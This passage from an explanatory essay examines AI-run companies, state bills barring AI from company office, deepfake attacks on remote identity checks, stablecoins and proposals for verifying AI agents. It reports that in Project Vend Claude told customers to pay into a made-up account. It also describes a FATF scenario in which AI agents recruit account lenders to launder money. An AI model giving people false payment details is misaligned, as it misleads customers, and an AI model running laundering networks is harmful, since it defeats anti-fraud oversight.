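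Later events fit LoPucki's argument less neatly, because competition for registrations has made reform harder but not impossible. He cited an estimate that a bill to make American companies report their owners had a 1 percent chance of passing, yet Congress enacted such a law less than three years after his article appeared. The Treasury then exempted American companies, so the result is close to what he expected, but the federal government, which doesn't depend on registration fees, made that decision. Britain sells many registrations to foreigners and has tightened its checks anyway.

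LoPucki also lists motives for creating an ownerless company, including terrorism, philanthropy, curiosity and avoiding liability. But most business owners would have to give up control of a profitable firm to create one. He quotes the legal scholar Daniel Häusermann, who expects more demand for companies that software runs for human beneficiaries than for companies with no human beneficiaries. If Häusermann is right, firms like Alder will be more common than the ones LoPucki fears.

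### Banning AI from company office

Lawmakers in 12 US states have introduced bills to deny AI legal status since 2022, and Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have banned AI personhood, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

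A ban on AI personhood does not clearly stop Bayern's technique, because the software only determines what an existing legal person, the LLC, will do, without becoming a person itself. Some newer bills go further. Ohio's House Bill 469, as introduced, would bar AI systems from serving as an officer, director, manager "or similar role" in any company, and would void any such appointment. Missouri's Senate Bill 859 has a similar clause. The Missouri bill would also stop AI systems from owning property and declare them incapable of bearing fault or liability, according to Didonna (2026), in *Bills would prohibit AI from being spouses, therapists and managers*.

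The words "similar role" might cover software that an operating agreement puts in charge of an LLC. Ohio's bill would also attribute property associated with an AI system to whoever is responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. That could give an ownerless company a human to answer for it. But the developer, deployer and operator may be three different people or firms, and the bill would leave courts to choose among them.

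Critics object for other reasons. The Regulatory Review calls such laws premature and too categorical, and AI Frontiers argues that legislators should keep their options open. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?*, which summarises a report on the bills, agrees with some of the sponsors' concerns but predicts that the bills will do little about the real risks.

A state's ban may also not apply to companies formed in other states. The LessWrong post *Ohio House Bill 469* asks how a change to Ohio law could void appointments in those companies. Under the usual American rule, the state where a company was formed governs its internal affairs, so a founder who wanted to avoid Ohio's ban could form the company in another state and still do business in Ohio.

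None of this would affect Alder, even if it were an Ohio company, because its director, Ana, is human. The bill would forbid her to appoint the AI system as director, but as introduced it doesn't clearly forbid her to stay on as director and approve whatever the system recommends.

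## How does AI change identity checks and the need for a bank?

A nominee with a genuine passport can satisfy a KYC check because the check mostly shows that the named person exists. Generated pictures and video could make even that uncertain. If software can produce a believable passport photo and a matching face, an AI-run firm could invent a manager instead of hiring one. Good defences against this exist, but many banks don't yet use them. The firm could also avoid banks by keeping its money in cryptocurrency, but only as long as its customers and suppliers accept cryptocurrency too.

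### What happens in a remote check

People who open an account online usually don't meet anyone from the bank. They photograph an identity document, and software reads the details and looks for signs of forgery. They take a selfie, which a second program compares with the photo on the document. A third program runs a liveness check, which is meant to confirm that a living person is in front of the camera rather than a printout or a screen. The bank also looks up the details in databases such as credit files and sanctions lists. When the customer is a company, the bank can run the same checks on each owner or manager it has to identify.

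Image generators weaken the three steps that rely on pictures. They don't affect the database lookup, but a criminal can pass that with a real person's stolen details. FinCEN (2024) warned American banks that criminals had paired generated photos with stolen or invented personal details, opened accounts, and used them to launder money from other frauds. Since 2023 banks had filed more reports of suspected deepfakes, which are realistic but fake pictures, audio or video. Banks often spotted the forgeries only when they rechecked the documents. The alert gives no number of cases, so it shows that the method works but not how often.

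FATF's *Horizon Scan AI and Deepfakes*, published in 2025, reports similar cases. In one country, criminals combined their own details with their victims' to create "hybrid" identities, which they used to open accounts and get past facial recognition. In another case, criminals staged a video conference with imitations of senior executives and persuaded a finance chief to transfer $25 million. That case didn't involve opening an account, but a bank employee who interviews a new customer by video could be deceived in the same way.

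Companies also submit pictures and documents. One FATF scenario describes a sanctions evader who sets up shell trading companies with AI-generated invoices, product catalogues, websites and emails between people who don't exist. FATF drew several of its scenarios from real cases but doesn't identify which. Websites and invoices were never strong evidence of a real business, but faking them used to take some work, which made shells a little easier to spot.

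### Fewer forgeries, but better ones

Forgery has become less common in at least one large dataset. Entrust's *The Professionalization of Fraud* covers the identity checks the company ran in 195 countries between September 2025 and August 2026. Entrust classed 2.5 percent of documents as fraudulent, down from 3.1 percent a year earlier and the lowest rate in the eight years of the series. Fraud rates at traditional banks were 81 percent lower than in 2024. Crypto businesses had the highest rate of any industry, at 5.8 percent, down from 9.5 percent.

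Over the same year, the share of forgeries that Entrust rated as easy to spot fell from 97.8 to 59.8 percent. Combined with the fraud rates, these shares imply that harder forgeries rose from about 7 to about 100 in every 10,000 documents. This fourteenfold rise is so steep that a change in how Entrust grades forgeries may explain part of it.

Most of the forgeries are also not made with AI. Printed counterfeits made up 61 percent of document fraud, up from 32 percent in 2024, while the share of digitally altered documents halved. Detected deepfakes did rise by 165 percent, to about one every three minutes, and 93.5 percent of them targeted financial services. But that increase is in the number of deepfakes, which can grow faster than the rate. Entrust reports that a related attack, in which someone feeds ready-made images into a check instead of using a live camera, grew by 224 percent in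 number and 40 percent in rate. If both figures cover the same checks, Entrust must have run more than twice as many checks as the year before, so some of the growth in deepfakes probably reflects growth in its business.

All these figures count only the attempts that Entrust caught, and Entrust sells defences against them. The *Identity Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from Shufti, a rival, puts identity fraud at 22.49 percent of crypto verifications in the first half of 2026, nearly four times Entrust's figure for the industry. The two companies have different customers and may define fraud differently, so the fall within Entrust's own data is more informative than the level in either report.

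### How often the checks go wrong

The US Department of Homeland Security has independently tested remote identity checks with volunteers and with forgeries that its investigators supplied. It set one minimum standard for detecting forgeries and another for accepting genuine customers.

Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that five of the seven document-checking systems accepted too many forgeries and four refused too many genuine documents. Microblink, which had the best results, reports accepting 0.88 percent of forgeries and refusing 3.15 percent of genuine documents. The table applies three systems' error rates to 10,000 applicants and assumes that 2.5 percent of the documents are forged, as in Entrust's data.

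| System | Forgeries accepted | Genuine documents refused | Among 250 forgeries | Among 9,750 genuine documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microblink | 0.88% | 3.15% | 2 accepted | 307 refused |
| System 5 | 13.8% | 0.6% | 35 accepted | 59 refused |
| System 4 | Over 10% | Over 97% | More than 25 accepted | More than 9,450 refused |

Even with the best system, more than half of the people refused would be honest, because honest applicants far outnumber dishonest ones. System 5 refuses fewer honest applicants but accepts about 16 times as many forgeries as the best system. System 4 accepts forgeries more than three times as often as genuine documents, so forgeries would make up a larger share of the documents a bank accepted than of those it received. The test used genuine licences only from Maryland and California, and results for foreign passports could be better or worse.

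Face matching did much better, with ten of 16 systems meeting the department's minimum standards and five meeting its stricter goals. But the median system wrongly matched people of similar demographic background about 11 times as often as randomly chosen pairs, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. The higher rate is the relevant one because someone using a stolen passport will pick one whose owner looks like them.

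Liveness checks fell in between. Passive checks only analyse the picture, while active ones require the customer to do something, such as turn their head. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that only one of the 12 passive systems stopped enough attacks to meet the standard. That system, made by Paravision, let through 1.7 percent of attacks and refused fewer than 0.5 percent of real people. One active system stopped every attack but refused about 6 percent of real people.

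If a bank combined Microblink's document check with Paravision's liveness check, and the errors were independent, about 3.6 percent of honest applicants would fail at least one step, because the two false rejection rates roughly add. A forger who had to fake both the document and the face would pass both about 1.5 times in 10,000, because the chances of passing each check multiply. That low rate applies only to forgers who show a fake to a camera. The liveness test did not cover attacks that bypass the camera, which Entrust found to be growing fast.

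Whether a bank's software refuses an honest customer may depend on the customer's phone. In an earlier round of the government's tests, error rates varied significantly with the type of smartphone, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*. Most banks presumably let a refused customer try again or send the case to an employee, so a refusal by the software is often only a nuisance. But remote checks were supposed to save the cost of employees' time, and each extra attempt also gives a forger another chance.

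### Evidence that a picture generator can't make

The best way to counter forged pictures of documents is to check the data on a document's chip instead. Most modern passports have a chip that stores the holder's details and photo, along with a digital signature from the issuing country. A phone can read the chip, and the bank can check the signature using that country's public key. If anyone has altered the photo or the name, the check fails. An image generator can't produce a valid signature, because that requires a secret key held by the government.

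The chip shows that the data are genuine, but the bank still has to check that the passport belongs to the applicant. It therefore keeps the selfie and the liveness check, and compares the selfie with the reliable photo from the chip. A bigger limitation is that many Americans have no passport, and ordinary American driving licences have no such chip. Licences from Texas, California and Florida are the three documents Entrust most often finds forged, and together they account for 35 percent of the document fraud it finds.

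Government digital identity uses the same kind of signature without the paper document. EU law requires every member state to offer its residents a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026, and banks will have to accept it about a year later. The wallet is a phone app that holds signed credentials, and its user can share only the ones a business needs. A bank that receives a name this way can be confident that a government has identified that person, but it learns nothing about whether the person runs the company. If a criminal got a wallet in a false name, every business that trusted the wallet would accept that name.

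Banks can use AI as well, and FATF describes a case much like the shell-company problem. A bank noticed that a company's payments were odd in size and timing, and asked for photographs of its premises. The bank's software compared them with others on file and found that the shopfront's background strongly resembled that in a forgery submitted by an earlier high-risk customer. The bank concluded that the business was probably fictitious. It could detect this because it had kept the earlier forgery, which a newly opened bank would not have had.

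FinCEN's advice likewise relies on comparison. The agency suggests looking for documents that contradict one another, customers whose location doesn't fit their profile, and groups of similar accounts that act together. A generated passport can look perfect even when the customer's other details make no sense. These clues only justify a closer look, because an honest AI-run firm can closely resemble a shell company. FATF gives no error rate for this kind of screening, so it's hard to know how many honest companies would come under suspicion for every fictitious one.

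### Can a firm do without a bank?

Cryptocurrency lets a firm hold money without an account at any institution. Whoever knows a secret number, called a private key, can spend the coins at the matching address on a public ledger. Software can store this key as easily as a person can. In a self-held wallet (FATF calls it "unhosted"), the owner keeps the key and nobody has to approve the owner first, so none of the checks described so far takes place.

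Ordinary cryptocurrencies are awkward to do business in because their prices swing. A stablecoin's price swings much less because its issuer promises to redeem each token for a fixed amount, usually one dollar, and holds reserves to back the promise. An AI-run firm could charge customers in stablecoins, use them to pay for computing power and keep the profit in its own wallet.

An AI-run firm that used stablecoins instead of a bank account would still run into regulated businesses in several places. An exchange that swaps tokens for dollars must identify its customers in most large economies, much as a bank does, and the firm will need an exchange if its landlord, its employees or the tax office want ordinary money. Suppose it earns stablecoins and spends $8,000 a month, of which $2,000 must be in dollars. It can keep 75 percent of its spending away from banks and exchanges, but it can't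 stay in business without paying the rest in dollars. Somebody with an exchange account has to convert that money, and the exchange will have that person's name, though the person may be a hired nominee.

Dealers in valuable goods may also be gatekeepers. In March 2026, FATF published a report on stablecoins and self-held wallets, and the Singapore Ministry of Law's *FATF Publications* (2026) relayed the report's warning to the dealers in precious metals and stones that the ministry regulates.

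A stablecoin issuer can freeze the tokens at a particular address, whoever holds them, which no bank can do with cash. Tether and Circle, which issue the two largest dollar stablecoins, have done so for the authorities. A freeze can stop a firm that nobody has identified. It doesn't reveal who controls the firm, but anyone who wants the money back has to come forward and explain whose it is. Bitcoin has no issuer, so a firm that feared a freeze could hold bitcoin instead and accept the price swings.

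American law is starting to require these powers. The GENIUS Act, which President Trump signed in July 2025, treats stablecoin issuers as financial institutions under the main anti-money-laundering law. They must identify their customers and be able to freeze tokens when lawfully ordered to. In October 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, issued its final rule under the Act. *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026) reports that the rule and the Act both take effect on 18 January 2027, and that the rule covers areas including reserves, redemption and custody.

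The OCC left money laundering and sanctions to a separate set of rules, which it will write with the Treasury. Its announcement, reprinted in Traders Magazine's *US Office Of The Comptroller Of The Currency Finalizes Rule* (2026), praised the Act for cementing America's place as "the crypto capital of the world". The rules still to come matter more for finding a human than the one just finalized. An issuer's customers, in the usual sense, are those who buy tokens from it or redeem them. A firm that is paid in tokens by its clients and uses them to pay its suppliers may never deal with the issuer. If the new rules require issuers to identify only direct customers, most holders will stay anonymous.

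### How AI agents pay

Most businesses still want to be paid by card or bank transfer, and in 2025 and 2026 technology and payment companies built ways for AI agents to pay by these methods. *Provable Authority* (2026) outlines the main ones. Google's Agent Payments Protocol records the user's permission as a signed "mandate" and cryptographically links it to the details of the purchase, so nobody can change them later without detection. OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol standardises how an agent goes through a shop's checkout. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets a merchant confirm that an agent is the one it claims to be.

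A merchant can learn from these systems that a user approved a purchase or that a known agent is making it, but neither is a KYC check. When a verified person is behind the payment, it is usually because a card issuer or bank identified the account holder long before the agent was involved. For a company card, the issuer knows the company and whoever it named as its owners and managers, so the agent's payments are as traceable as the company was when it opened the account.

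Stablecoin payments lack even this link. In 2025 the American exchange Coinbase launched x402, a protocol that lets software pay for web services directly. The payer needs only a funded wallet, so the seller may not know who sent the money. The protocol suits small purchases such as data or computing time, which are what an AI-run firm would buy most.

*Provable Authority* proposes a system closer to a company's controls on its staff. The company keeps one record of who may spend what, covering both employees and AI agents. Before a payment goes through, the system checks the agent's authority and remaining limits, then issues a single-use credential. A supplier could then see that the agent had the company's permission, but would not learn who controls the company, since the company keeps the record.

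The best-known case of an AI "owning" money is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that the New Zealand researcher Andy Ayrey ran on the social network X. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. Strangers later created a joke cryptocurrency around its posts and sent the bot tokens that were worth more than a million dollars for a time. Ayrey controlled the wallet and oversaw what the bot posted, so anyone with a claim against Truth Terminal would have known whom to sue.

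Anthropic went further in 2025 with Project Vend, in which its model Claude ran a small shop in the company's office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people from the firm Andon Labs restocked the shelves. The shop lost money, and for a while Claude told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. Current models are far more capable, so this is weak evidence about what they can do. But in both cases humans supplied the starting money and the legal identity, and neither AI formed a company. An agent can easily fill in an incorporation form, but in Britain it would then need a director who had already passed an identity check.

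FATF describes a more worrying arrangement, in which AI agents recruit and manage people who lend out their bank accounts, then spread payments across hundreds of those accounts. Humans do very little in this scheme, but it can't work without their names.

### Could agents carry proof of who is behind them?

Today, AI agents often use websites through their users' logins, so a site can't tell whether the person or the software acted. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this impersonation and warns that it leaves gaps in accountability. Researchers have proposed several kinds of credential to fill those gaps, and each would prove something different.

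*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each running instance of an AI system, roughly one user's session with it. The ID would consist of a unique identifier and any information people attach to it, such as safety certificates or past incidents. If one instance started others, an investigator could use linked IDs to trace them back to the original. An aircraft's tail number similarly lets people look up that plane's maintenance history.

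An agent ID does not have to include anyone's name. Chan and colleagues think that adding the user's identity may be appropriate only where the stakes are high, and that perhaps only governments should see it. They also say that services should still admit agents without IDs, although a payment service might limit how fast such agents can transact. That is sensible for a new idea, but a firm with something to hide could use agents without IDs.

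A valid ID can still contain false information. Cryptography can show that nobody altered the ID in transit, that it came from its stated author and that it belongs to the agent presenting it, but the recipient still has to trust the author. That is easier when a large AI company runs the agent than when the owner runs it on a private server and writes the ID. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that someone could also steal an ID.

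*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) starts with the user's identity instead. The user logs in with an identity provider, such as Google, registers the agent there, and then signs a delegation token. The token is a digital statement of what the agent may do and until when, and it refers to both the user's identity and the agent's. A website that receives the token can verify that it is dealing with an AI agent acting for a specific user, and that the user allowed this kind of action. The user can cancel the token early.

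This comes closer to naming an accountable human, because it records who gave the software its authority and who can take it away. Its weakness is that South and colleagues would let the token identify the user by either a robust digital identity or an ordinary email account, and an email account proves very little. The website also has to enforce the limits, since an agent that ignores its instructions may ignore its permissions.

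*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes recording an agent's owner, the human responsible for it, separately from any temporary permission to act. South and colleagues treat these two relationships together. If Alice owns an agent and gives it authority for a week, she remains responsible for it after the week ends. That would help someone investigating a month later, provided Alice is a real person and the true owner.

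Adler, Hitzig and colleagues proposed personhood credentials in 2024 to make it harder for one operator to pose as thousands of people. A government or another trusted body would check that someone is a real person and issue them a limited number of credentials. The holder could then prove to a website that they are human without revealing who they are. This anonymity protects ordinary users, but it makes the credentials unsuitable for finding a company's owner. South and colleagues suggest combining the credentials with delegation, so that a site could admit agents with a real person behind them.

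| Proposal | What it would prove | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Agent ID | Which instance of an AI system acted | Who owns or uses it, unless the ID includes that and its author is honest |
| Authenticated delegation | That a particular user gave this agent these permissions | Whether the user is a verified person, and whether they act for someone else |
| Personhood credential | That the holder is a real person | Which person, and what they are responsible for |

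These schemes are new, and the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged that it was too early to know whether they would be effective or practical on a large scale.

The strongest version would combine several of them. Suppose Ana proves her identity with a government wallet and signs a token that lets Alder's AI system spend up to $5,000 per purchase for the next 30 days. Alder's suppliers could check that a living, identified person had recently authorised the system, which no bank form records. If Ana lost interest in the company and stopped renewing the token, the system would lose its authority within a month.

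However, a nominee could sign the same token. The nominee director with 1,200 companies would have to renew 14,400 tokens a year, or about seven every working hour, which is easy for someone who doesn't read them. South and colleagues expect even honest users to tire of frequent requests and approve them without checking them properly.
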